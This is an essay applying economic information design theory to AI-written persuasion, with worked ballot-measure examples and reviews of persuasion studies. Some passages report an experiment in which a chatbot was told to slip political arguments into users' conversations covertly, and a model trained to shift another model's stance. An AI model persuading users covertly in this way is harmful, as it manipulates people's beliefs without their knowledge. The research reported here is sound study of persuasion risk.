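# What information design theory predicts when persuasive content costs almost nothing to produce

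## Senders, receivers and the costs that AI lowers

Information design is the branch of economic theory that studies what an interested party will let an audience learn, and what a rational audience will then believe. Its models cover prosecutors and judges, drug companies and regulators, and campaigns and voters. For most of the theory's history, a person had to write each persuasive message. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, now write one for a fraction of a cent. Some people expect audiences to believe too much as a result, and others expect them to stop believing anything. The theory makes it possible to work out when either would happen.

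### Beliefs and messages

A sender chooses messages to influence a decision. A receiver reads the messages and then decides, and an audience is a group of receivers. When a campaign has a language model write its leaflets, the campaign is the sender and the model is a tool. The prior is the probability the receiver assigns to a claim before reading the message, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterwards.

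Take a voter who faces a ballot measure that is either beneficial or harmful. The voter thinks there is a 30% chance that it is beneficial, and will approve it only at 50% or more. The campaign behind the measure wants approval either way. Suppose that a favorable economic analysis turns up for 80% of beneficial measures and for 20% of harmful ones, and that the voter knows this. Out of 100 such measures, 30 are beneficial and 24 of those come with an analysis; 70 are harmful and 14 of those come with one. So when the voter sees an analysis, Bayes' rule gives

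P(beneficial | analysis) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%,

and the voter approves. If no analysis appears, the posterior drops to about 10%.

The analysis persuades the voter because 80% of beneficial measures get one, compared with 20% of harmful measures. The voter starts at odds of 3 to 7 that a measure is beneficial and needs even odds to vote yes, so an analysis changes the vote only if it is at least 7/3 (about 2.3) times as likely for a beneficial measure as for a harmful one. The quality of the prose matters only insofar as it affects that ratio. If analyses become so easy to write that 40% of harmful measures get one too, the posterior falls to 0.24 / 0.52, or 46%, and the voter rejects the measure, even if the analysis is word for word the same as before.

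That last step assumes that the voter has noticed the change. Economists call a set of strategies and beliefs an equilibrium when nobody gains by changing strategy and the beliefs match what senders do. A voter who still thinks that only 20% of harmful measures come with an analysis is out of equilibrium and will approve measures that a better-informed voter would reject.

The old analyses were also more informative than the new ones in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, meaning that they were at least as useful to every decision-maker, whatever the decision. Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. For example, a lenient source might endorse every beneficial measure and half the harmful ones, while a strict source endorses half the beneficial measures and no harmful ones. Only the strict source is useful to our voter, because its endorsement proves that a measure is beneficial,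 whereas the lenient source's endorsement raises the posterior only to 46%. But a voter who needs just a 10% chance of benefit would find only the lenient source useful, so neither source is more informative than the other.

### Five costs

"Persuasion is getting cheaper" can refer to any of five costs: the sender's costs of writing a message, delivering it, and sometimes lying in it, and the receiver's costs of reading and checking it. AI affects these costs very differently.

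The cost of writing has fallen the most. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used press reports to estimate that Russian influence operations paid their staff an average of $0.44 per post, based on wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an expected output of roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour. Generating a post of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the leading models of 2023 cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024.

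Much of that saving disappears if a person has to read every draft. Let h be the cost of a human-written post, c the model's charge per draft, α the number of drafts a reviewer can read in the time it takes to write one post, and p the share of drafts that are usable. One usable post then costs (h/α + c)/p. If h is $0.44 and a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer and keeps half the drafts, a usable post costs about $0.18, nearly all of it wages. Musser estimated that such teams could save up to 70% with a highly reliable model. Because most of the remaining cost is wages, cheaper tokens would reduce it far less than a model good enough to use without review.

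Token prices have fallen anyway. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running the newest models rises. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, among the strongest models on public sale in late 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens. A 40-token post therefore costs $0.0016, not counting the prompt or any reasoning, which is within Musser's range for 2023. A sender who insists on the best model pays about what GPT-4 cost then and gets far better writing. At $0.50 per million tokens, the same post costs $0.00002.

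*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that cheap production will have its largest political effects among actors with little capacity of their own. That seems right for the ballot measure, where the well-funded campaign could always afford writers but the neighborhood group on the other side could not. AI lowers the writing cost per reader most for messages that differ from one reader to the next, such as replies, letters and conversations. A television advertisement needs only one script for millions of viewers, so its writing cost per viewer was close to zero long before AI.

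Better language models don't change the cost of delivering content, because phone companies, platforms and advertising auctions set it. The University of Cambridge runs an index of the cost of verifying fake accounts by text message. Verification is almost as cheap for American and British accounts as for Russian ones, but it is expensive for Japanese and Australian accounts because of SIM card prices and photo identification rules.

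A lying cost is a penalty that increases in proportion to a message's distance from the truth, such as a fine, lost customers or a bad conscience. AI does not change the fine. It does reduce the labor of making a false claim look well documented, but that labor is a writing cost. The distinction matters because a sender who writes for free may still have good reason to tell the truth.

AI gives receivers more to read and also summarizes it for them. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models readers who can choose between an AI synthesis and content from interested producers, and finds that the more balanced information from AI may push the remaining producers towards more polarized content. AI also makes claims easier to check where there is a public record to search, but it helps much less with claims about private intentions or unpublished data.

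### Why arguments took so much labor

Musser's $0.44 covers only the cost of producing text, which does not explain why litigation and advertising employ so many highly paid people. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, looks for the reason in computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

The sender in this model has a list of true facts and reports some of them. The problem is to decide whether P(beneficial | R) reaches the receiver's threshold for some selection R. With 30 facts there are more than a billion selections, and the sender cannot judge the facts one at a time, because what each fact implies depends on the others. For example, a low bid is good news about a bridge project until the voter learns that the bidder has never built a bridge.

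Wojtowicz's theorem is that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The published proof has a gap. It converts a known hard problem, exact cover, into a persuasion problem, but it treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two overlapped. The theorem is still true, because it can be proved using a different hard problem, set cover, instead. Suppose the voter has a list of worries. Each fact settles some of them but also rules out one of the ways the measure might have turned out well. The sender must therefore settle every worry with few enough facts to leave the good outcomes likely, and deciding whether a small enough collection exists is the set cover problem.

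A persuasive case can be very hard to find but easy to accept once somebody else has found it. Wojtowicz uses this asymmetry to explain why persuasion has needed so much skilled labor and why people remain open to it even when all the facts are public. The result concerns the worst case, however, and plenty of persuasion is easy. For example, a sender with a hundred independent measurements who wants to suggest a high average can just report the highest ones. The theorem applies to AI too, since the number of possible selections grows as fast for a machine as for a lawyer. But each attempt costs far less with a machine, so a campaign that used to pay for ten drafts can now pay for ten thousand.

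### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested whether these price falls reduce the cost of a vote to the same degree, as they would if writing were the main expense in persuasion. In their survey experiment, a conversation with a chatbot about college tuition for undocumented immigrants raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later, about as much as a video of a human advocate did. The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to the chatbot outside the experiment, through advertisements on Meta's platforms and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. If 5 points is the lasting effect, twenty conversations yield one additional supporter.

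| Route to the voter | Cost per contact | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Running the model cost around five cents per conversation. Twenty conversations came to about $1 of the $48 to $74 cost per voter, which varied by route. The rest went on advertising, payments and fees. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta ad, 73 wrote the chatbot two or more statements, so attention was scarce even among people the ad reached.

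I would not put much weight on the chatbot's apparent advantage over the YouTube ad.

The comparison assumes that the chatbot works as well outside the survey as in it, while the ad keeps only 1% of its measured effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the ad's cost to about $7 per voter. Writing is a small share of the chatbot's cost whichever estimate is used, and would remain so with better models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer chatbots outperform campaign ads, by about half on the immigration question. If the lasting effect grew by as much, each persuaded voter would cost about a third less, and delivery would still account for nearly all of that cost.

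A sender who owns the channel doesn't have to pay for advertising but still has to wait for a chance to raise its message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and told the assistant to slip in arguments about a universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. They paid users to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the users assigned to this assistant had encountered the topic. The team then added economic news and suggested questions to the service, but 40% of those users still had not encountered the topic by the end of the eight weeks. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas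 the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

### Skepticism, discernment and manipulation

Lower writing costs can still change how valuable a message is to the people it does reach. Describing that change requires exact definitions of three terms.

Skepticism is how far a receiver discounts messages, whether true or false. Discernment is how well a receiver tells true messages from false ones. Suppose a reader believes 80% of true messages and 60% of false ones, and a warning about AI-written text lowers these figures to 60% and 40%. The reader is now more skeptical but no more discerning, because the gap is still 20 points. If true and false messages are equally common, a reader who believes 80% of true messages and 20% of false ones is as skeptical overall as the warned reader, but three times as discerning, because the gap is 60 points.

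Manipulation means moving someone's belief away from what a reader who understood the senders' strategies would believe. The receiver in Wojtowicz's model takes the reported facts at face value and never considers what the sender left out, so a sender can manipulate that receiver thoroughly without saying anything false, by carefully choosing which true facts to report.

A voter can also be wrong without having been manipulated. The voter who knew the 80% and 20% figures raised their belief that the measure was beneficial from 30% to 63% and approved it. The campaign persuaded that voter without manipulating them, even though 37% of the measures approved on such evidence will turn out to be harmful.

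Now suppose that harmful measures come with an analysis 40% of the time, but the voter, who has grown suspicious, guesses 30%. The voter's posterior falls from 63% to 53%, but the correct posterior is 46%. The voter therefore approves a measure that an informed reader would reject, and is more manipulated than before despite being more skeptical.

A sender can also benefit directly from distrust. With the original figures, an analysis should raise the voter's belief from 30% to 63%. An opponent of the measure can prevent this without discussing the measure, by convincing the voter that AI wrote all such analyses and that none of them means anything. The voter's belief then stays at 30%, and the voter votes no.

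## A sender who commits to what the audience will learn

In the ballot example, a favorable analysis turned up for 80% of beneficial measures and 20% of harmful ones, and the campaign did not control either figure. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the sender choose such figures and worked out the sender's best choice when the receiver knows which figures were chosen. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, with the same 30% prior and 50% threshold as the ballot example.

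### The campaign's best study

The campaign announces the design of a study before anyone knows whether the measure is beneficial. The study produces a favorable or an unfavorable result, which the campaign has to publish. The voter knows the design, sees the result, updates by Bayes' rule and votes. Economists call this setup Bayesian persuasion.

A study's design matters to the voter only through two probabilities, the chance of a favorable result if the measure is beneficial and the chance of one if it is harmful. A campaign can raise the second probability without falsifying anything. For example, it might commission a study that tests only whether the measure creates jobs in its first year, which every beneficial measure does and some harmful ones do too.

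The best design for the campaign gives a favorable result to every beneficial measure and to 3/7 of the harmful ones. Out of 100 measures, all 30 beneficial ones and 30 of the 70 harmful ones get a favorable result. A measure with a favorable result therefore has a 50% chance of being beneficial, which is just enough for the voter to approve it, so the voter approves all 60. The table compares this design with the alternatives, counting a decision as right if the voter approves a beneficial measure or rejects a harmful one.

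| Study | Favorable if beneficial | Favorable if harmful | Measures approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 70% |
| Perfectly accurate | 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| The earlier example | 80% | 20% | 38% | 80% |
| The campaign's best | 100% | 43% | 60% | 70% |

The study that most helps the campaign raises approval from 0% to 60% but leaves the voter no better off than with no study at all. Even so, the campaign does not manipulate the voter, who knows that half of the approved measures are harmful.

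An unfavorable result from this study proves that the measure is harmful, while a favorable one leaves the voter exactly undecided. Both features serve the campaign's interest. If some beneficial measures got unfavorable results, the campaign could win more votes by giving them favorable ones. If a favorable result made the voter strictly prefer to approve, the campaign could give favorable results to a few more harmful measures. The solution assumes that an undecided voter sides with the campaign, but this assumption matters little. If 29 harmful measures got favorable results instead of 30, the campaign would get 59% approval from a voter who strictly prefers to approve. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show that the sender's payoff generally doesn't depend on how the receiver breaks ties.

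### Why approval stops at 60%

A receiver who understands the study cannot expect it to raise or lower their belief on average. If a favorable result would raise the belief, an unfavorable one must lower it, and the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior. For the campaign's best study, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. For the earlier 80/20 example, 0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10% also comes to 30%.

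The voter approves only when their belief is at least 50%, and their belief averages 30%, so the voter can approve at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that some study can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. The sender can therefore choose the posteriors first and work out the study afterwards. The chance of a result in a given state is the posterior for that state after the result, times how often the result occurs overall, divided by the prior for that state. The chance of a favorable result on a harmful measure is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

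The general method is geometric. Let v(μ) be the campaign's payoff when the voter believes with probability μ that the measure is beneficial. It is 0 for any μ below 0.5 and 1 from there up. A study that splits the voter's belief between two values gives the campaign a payoff on the straight line joining those two points of the graph, read off at the prior. The best payoff available at every prior is then the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call the concave closure. Here it is

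V(μ) = 2μ for μ up to 0.5, and V(μ) = 1 above that,

so V(0.3) = 0.6. The gap between V and v is what the campaign gains from persuasion. With a voter who starts at 45%, it can get approval 90% of the time, but with one who starts at 5%, only 10%. A voter who starts above 50% already approves, and the campaign should tell that voter nothing. The same picture covers other payoffs. If the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, the closure is the function itself and silence is best. If it is convex, the sender should disclose everything.

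Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication gives a sender more than this. So 60% is an upper limit for every campaign facing voters with this prior and this threshold, however good its writers or software. If a campaign got 70% of such measures approved, some voters must have misjudged what its messages meant.

### Free messages and costly evidence

In this model, the campaign already pays nothing to run its study or tell people about it, so cheaper writing doesn't change the result. The voter's beliefs still have to average to 30%, and approval stays at 60%. The model therefore predicts that when a sender can commit, cheap writing makes audiences neither more skeptical nor easier to manipulate.

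Gathering evidence can be expensive even when writing persuasive text is free. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) assume that a study costs the sender k times the reduction in uncertainty it is expected to produce. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ μ ln μ, which is highest when both possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. They calculate the reduction for an observer who initially assigns each possibility a 50% chance, so a study's cost doesn't depend on what the receiver believes.

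If winning is worth 1 to the campaign and k is 0, approval is 60%, as before. At k = 2, approval falls below half. Gentzkow and Kamenica report 43%, although their cost formula gives about 46%. Roughly a quarter of the beneficial measures now get an unfavorable result, because making such a result certain proof of harm costs too much. At k = 10, the campaign gathers almost no evidence and wins almost no votes.

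A language model that only writes does not change k. One that runs surveys, searches records or analyzes data may lower it, and the campaign would then win more votes. The voter in the ballot example would gain nothing, since 70% of decisions are right at every value of k. In other cases, a change in k can help or hurt the receiver. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which the receiver does better when evidence becomes more expensive, because the sender switches to revealing something the receiver cares about more.

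### Who can commit

If the campaign could quietly replace an unfavorable study with a favorable one, it would do so every time. All 100 measures would then have favorable studies, so the voter's posterior would stay at 30% and no measure would pass. Being unable to make this substitution raises the campaign's approval rate from zero to 60%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings in which a rule or practice does commit the sender. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Schools fix their grading policies in advance, and a soft drink maker that holds a public taste test lets the audience see the result as it happens. Commitment does not always require full publication. If the receiver knows which study the sender ran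 and can verify whatever the sender reports, the sender may be free to withhold results, because the receiver will assume the worst about anything missing.

An anonymous account posting about a ballot measure has none of these constraints. It has no registry entry, no license and no reputation to lose, and its owner can open another account if it is banned. Its readers don't know what rule it uses to choose its messages, whereas the voter in the theoretical model has to know the rule to interpret the result. A language model is, in a sense, a rule for turning facts into messages, so a campaign could try to commit by publishing the instructions it gives the language model. But readers would need proof that a message came from those instructions, and that the campaign hadn't generated fifty versions and posted the one it liked.

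A sender's ability to produce many versions of a message may be a smaller problem than the audience's inability to verify them. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a sender who gathers information in private, then chooses what to disclose to a receiver who doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run. Under general conditions, the sender does as well as one with full commitment. This result depends on the receiver being able to verify whatever the sender discloses. Lab results and court records can meet that standard, but a well-written paragraph from an unknown account usually cannot.

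### A rule that holds only some of the time

Most real senders fall between a registered trial and an anonymous account. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models these intermediate cases. The sender announces a study as before. With probability x, the receiver gets the study's true result. With probability 1 − x, the sender learns the facts and sends whatever message it likes, as in cheap talk. The receiver knows x but cannot tell which has happened.

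A campaign with a free hand sends whatever message wins approval, for harmful measures as well as beneficial ones. So at least a share 1 − x of harmful measures get a favorable report. The voter will act on such a report only if it reaches at most 3/7 of them, assuming that all the beneficial ones get it. If the announced study itself passes a share q of harmful measures, the condition is

xq + (1 − x) ≤ 3/7, which means q ≤ 1 − 4/(7x).

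The right-hand side reaches zero at x = 4/7, or about 57%. Above that value, the campaign can make up for its interference by announcing a stricter study. At x = 80%, for example, the study may pass 2/7 of harmful measures instead of 3/7. With interference included, harmful measures then get a favorable report 3/7 of the time, and approval is still 60%.

When x is below 4/7, even a perfectly accurate study can't win the voter's approval. At x = 50%, interference alone gives half of all harmful measures a favorable report, so a favorable report raises the voter's posterior to only 46%. Reserving a special phrase for genuine results wouldn't help, because the campaign would also use it in the reports it interfered with. Approval therefore drops from 60% to zero as soon as x falls below 4/7.

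### How many uncontrolled messages a channel can carry

The same arithmetic applies to a channel that mixes messages from many sources. A message is controlled if its sender followed an announced rule, and uncontrolled if its sender chose it freely after learning the facts. If a reader sees one message at random and cannot tell the two kinds apart, x is the share of the channel's messages that are controlled.

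| Uncontrolled messages per 100 controlled | Controlled share (x) | Harmful measures the rule may pass | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 43% | 60% |
| 25 | 80% | 29% | 60% |
| 50 | 67% | 14% | 60% |
| 75 | 57% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 | 50% | no rule works | 0% |

The channel can carry three uncontrolled messages for every four controlled ones. The cost of writing used to help keep uncontrolled messages under that limit. A million extra posts would have cost about $440,000 to write at the wages Musser estimated, and now cost about $20 with a cheap model. Delivery still costs money in many places, but much less in comment threads, product reviews and public consultations. A sender gains by adding an uncontrolled message to a channel that people still believe, while most of the damage falls on other senders, and nothing in the model would make senders stop at the limit.

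So the prediction that cheap writing changes nothing always holds only for controlled messages. Uncontrolled messages also change nothing until they reach the limit, at which point rational readers ignore the whole channel. Approval stays at 60% up to that limit, so a platform that tracked only how many people it persuades would see no warning. The warning sign would be that the announced studies have to become steadily stricter.

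This reading stretches the model somewhat. Lipnowski and colleagues assume one sender and a fixed x, while a real channel has senders on both sides of a question. The reading also depends heavily on readers being unable to sort the controlled messages from the rest. If they could, the controlled messages would keep their 60% however many others surrounded them.

The limit also depends on how plausible the claim is to begin with. The largest uncontrolled share a channel can carry is the receiver's prior odds divided by the odds they need before acting. For the ballot measure, that is 3/7 divided by 1, or 43%. With the same threshold, the limit is 11% for a claim the receiver initially considers 10% likely, and 82% for one they consider 45% likely. As the uncontrolled share grows, receivers therefore stop acting on surprising claims long before plausible ones, even if the surprising claims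 are true.

The voter loses nothing at the limit where the campaign loses everything, because 70% of the voter's decisions are right on either side of it. This is because the campaign designed the study for its own benefit. If the controlled messages instead came from a neutral office that always reports the truth, the voter would be right every time when there were no uncontrolled messages, 86% of the time at x = 80%, and 70% of the time at x = 4/7, which is no better than having no information. In that case the voter's accuracy falls gradually, and the whole loss has occurred by the time the voter stops reading.

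Weaker commitment sometimes helps the audience. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state commissions a central bank report to attract investment, and a firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, and nothing if it thinks the chance is below 1/4. With full commitment, the leader chooses a vague report that leaves the firm at either 3/4 or 1/4. Investment averages 1.5, and the firm earns no more than it would without the report. If the report is genuine only two-thirds of the time, the leader has to make the genuine report fully accurate for good news to be believable. Investment then averages 1.33, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Any further loss of credibility makes the report useless, and the firm invests 1.

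The voter gets no such benefit, because the campaign's unfavorable results already prove harm, leaving no vagueness to remove. When a sender hides some bad news, moderate distrust can lead the sender to reveal it. Sudden collapses, however, are a general feature of the model. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that one occurs at some prior and some value of x whenever commitment has any value to the sender. They also prove that a collapse almost never occurs right at x = 100%, so a small number of uncontrolled messages is usually harmless.

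### Commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested these predictions on 384 students at New York University. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver won $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. So the prior probability of red was 1/3, the threshold for guessing red was 1/2, and in theory persuasion required a commitment level of at least 50%.

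Senders first used sliders to set how often each color of ball would produce each message, and receivers saw these settings. Senders then learned the color and could secretly change the plan, except in the groups with 100% commitment. The message came from the original plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group, and everyone knew the probability. Half of the groups let senders say anything, while the rest required the messages "red" and "blue" to be true but always allowed a neutral message instead. Participants played 25 rounds, changing partners after each one, and the analysis uses the last ten.

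The researchers scored the messages by how closely an ideal Bayesian's guesses would track the ball's color, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Commitment | Senders can say anything: predicted | Observed | "Red" and "blue" must be true: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When senders could say anything, their messages carried no information at 20% commitment and a fair amount at 80%, with almost no further gain at 100%. The theory predicts this pattern on either side of the threshold. The students also behaved as the theory assumes when they could back out. In the group with 80% commitment, the original plans scored 0.43 and the secret revisions 0.02, because senders who drew a blue ball mostly switched to "red." Receivers anticipated this, and they barely adjusted their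 guesses to the announced plan at 20% commitment but adjusted them strongly at 100%.

The experiment cannot show whether trust collapses all at once, because no group had a commitment level between 20% and 80%. Its receivers also had an easier job than most readers. They could see the sender's plan on the screen and knew the exact probability that it applied, while someone reading blender reviews has to guess both.

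Senders did worse than predicted, largely because many of them didn't use the commitment they had. In the 80% group, 46% of strategies were close to the theory's, but another 30% sent "red" for every ball in both the original plan and the revision, as though the plan didn't bind them. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. It also explains much of the gap in the last row of the table. With full commitment, requiring the truth should make no difference, but the score was 0.77 with the requirement and 0.34 without it. A commitment-blind sender always says "red" when free to say anything, but reveals everything when required to tell the truth. This gives anyone trying to keep a channel informative a reason to favor checkable evidence over promises about how senders will behave.

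Receivers also departed from ideal Bayesian behavior. They gradually became more likely to guess red as the evidence for red improved, whereas the theory predicts a sharp jump at 50%. A sender facing such receivers earns more by being somewhat more informative than is optimal in theory. A campaign, for example, would lose many real voters if it left them at exactly 50%.

### Language models as senders

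Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had seven language models argue for 475 claims drawn from online debates and earlier persuasion studies. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its stance on each claim on a seven-point scale. The strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved that stance by an average of 0.23 points after one message and 1.27 points after three rounds. The three-round average was 1.04 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for a copy of the receiver.

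Cheng and You also trained a small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the receiver moved in its favor. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 before training to 0.38 after. The improvement carried over, though unevenly, to two receivers it had not trained with. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of how far a current model could move the same receiver. Within the study, more capable models generally gained more.

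Cheng and You's study builds on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory but leaves out commitment. In its formal setup, the sender learns the true state before writing and is not bound by a rule that the receiver can see. The results also fit poorly with a Bayesian receiver. If the receiver's stance is its average belief rounded to the nearest point, the averaging rule lets a sender gain at most one point from the rounding, but DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27. Either the receiver's initial stances were too low for these particular claims, or it gave the arguments more weight than a reader who understood the sender would have.

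Cheng and You checked the receiver against human judgment by asking 45 people to review 149 of the conversations, and found that its changes of mind were mostly reasonable in direction and size. But each change can look reasonable to someone reading one conversation even if the changes always favor the sender. The choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. With Llama as the receiver, the seven senders' average gains from a single message ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 points. When DeepSeek-R1 sent its message to Mistral-7B instead, the gain was 1.48 points.

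## A sender who can say anything: cheap talk and the cost of lying

Most people who write about a ballot measure are engaging in cheap talk, meaning that their messages cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey when the receiver knows that the sender is biased. The paper assumed that messages were free at a time when writers cost money, so cheap AI text makes the assumption more accurate without changing the result.

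### An adviser with a known bias

Suppose a city engineer knows how much money a bridge repair requires, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the city council initially thinks every amount is equally likely. The council wants to spend exactly the required amount. The engineer wants it to spend 5 more, and the council knows this.

The engineer cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the council believed such figures, an engineer who saw a need of 40 would report 45. If the council then subtracted 5 from every report, the engineer would report 50, and so on.

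Rough statements work better. In the most informative equilibrium, the engineer says only whether the need is low (below 13), medium (13 to 47) or high (above 47), and the council spends the midpoint of that range (about 7, 30 or 73). An engineer who sees a need of 40 would like the council to spend 45. No message achieves that, but saying "medium" leads the council to spend 30, which is closer to 45 than the 73 it would spend after hearing "high," so the engineer truthfully says "medium."

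At each boundary, the engineer must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages. At a need of 46.7, for example, the engineer wants 51.7, which is equally far from the council's responses to the two messages, 30 and 73.3. Because the engineer always wants a little more than is needed, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so high claims are vaguer than low ones. Three messages still reduce the council's typical error (the root mean square) from 29 points to 13.

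Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages always divide the scale into ranges like this. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired errors in the proof. The engineer can use seven ranges with a bias of 1 but only two with a bias of 10, and can convey nothing with a bias of 25 or more.

These figures are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the council ignores the engineer. The engineer then has no reason to match words to facts, so the council is right to ignore what the engineer says.

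A sender who posts a language model's draft without checking it may not know whether it is true. But *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) shows that a receiver sometimes does better when uncertain whether the sender knows anything.

### Why the campaign's word is worthless

The engineer is credible because for some needs the engineer would rather say "medium" than "high." The ballot campaign wants approval whatever the facts are, so in equilibrium every message it sends must give the same chance of approval. Otherwise it would send only the messages with the best chance. The voter's belief averages 30% across messages, so at least one message leaves it below the 50% threshold and gets no approval. Because every message has the same chance, none of them gets approval.

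That was already true of leaflets written by people. If voters ever learned anything from a campaign's leaflets, the leaflets cannot have been pure cheap talk. Perhaps only some campaigns could afford to produce good ones, which the next section covers, or perhaps lying carried a penalty.

### A price on lying

Suppose winning is worth 1 to the campaign, and calling a harmful measure beneficial costs it a fixed amount, such as an expected fine. If that amount is above 1, the campaign never lies, and the voter can believe what it says.

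With a fine of 0.5, lying would benefit the campaign if the voter believed every claim, but not if the voter believed none. In equilibrium, the campaign calls 3/7 of harmful measures beneficial. This leaves the voter indifferent between approving and rejecting the measures that the campaign calls beneficial, and the voter approves half of them. A lie then brings an expected gain of 0.5, equal to the fine.

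| Cost of a lie | Harmful measures called beneficial | Favorable claims that win approval | Measures approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 90% | 54% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 10% | 6% | 70% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The voter loses all the benefit of the campaign's messages as soon as lying becomes worthwhile. Lowering the cost of lying further makes the voter more skeptical but no less accurate, and the campaign lies no more often until lying is free. But the campaign's average payoff per measure, after subtracting the cost of its lies, falls from 0.27 when a lie costs 0.9 to 0.03 when a lie costs 0.1.

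### Exaggeration that readers subtract

Many claims come in degrees, and a bigger lie often costs more. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a lying cost that rises with the square of a message's distance from the truth, with no upper limit on what the sender can claim. The model has an equilibrium in which the sender exaggerates but the receiver can infer the exact truth, however small the lying cost. If the bridge engineer could claim any figure, however high, and cared as much about the size of the lie as about the council's decision, the overstatement would approach 5. At a tenth of that lying cost, it would approach 50. The council would work out the true figure in both cases.

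*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) gives a version with simple arithmetic. A firm reports its prospects to investors and gains 1 for every unit by which it raises their belief. If it exaggerates by z, it loses cz²/2, where c measures how costly lying is. Even an honest report contains some noise, because accounting rules and ordinary words fit the facts imperfectly. Investors therefore raise their belief by only b for each extra unit in the report, where b is the variance of the firm's prospects divided by the variance of an honest report. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the prospects, b is 0.8.

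One more unit of exaggeration raises investors' belief by b and costs the firm cz. The firm therefore exaggerates until cz = b, which gives

exaggeration = b/c and loss to the firm = b²/2c.

The table shows a firm whose honest report would be 1, when average prospects are 0.

| Lying cost (c) | Exaggeration | Report | Investors' belief | Firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
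| 0.1 | 8 | 9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 81 | 0.8 | 32 |
| 0 | no limit | anything | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, investors know how much to subtract, and the reports resolve 80% of their uncertainty. They subtract far more in the third row than in the first, but they learn exactly as much and the firm doesn't mislead them. The firm pays to exaggerate and gains nothing, because investors' beliefs are right on average. It still can't stop, because investors who expected an exaggeration of 80 would take an honest report of 1 to mean prospects of about −63.

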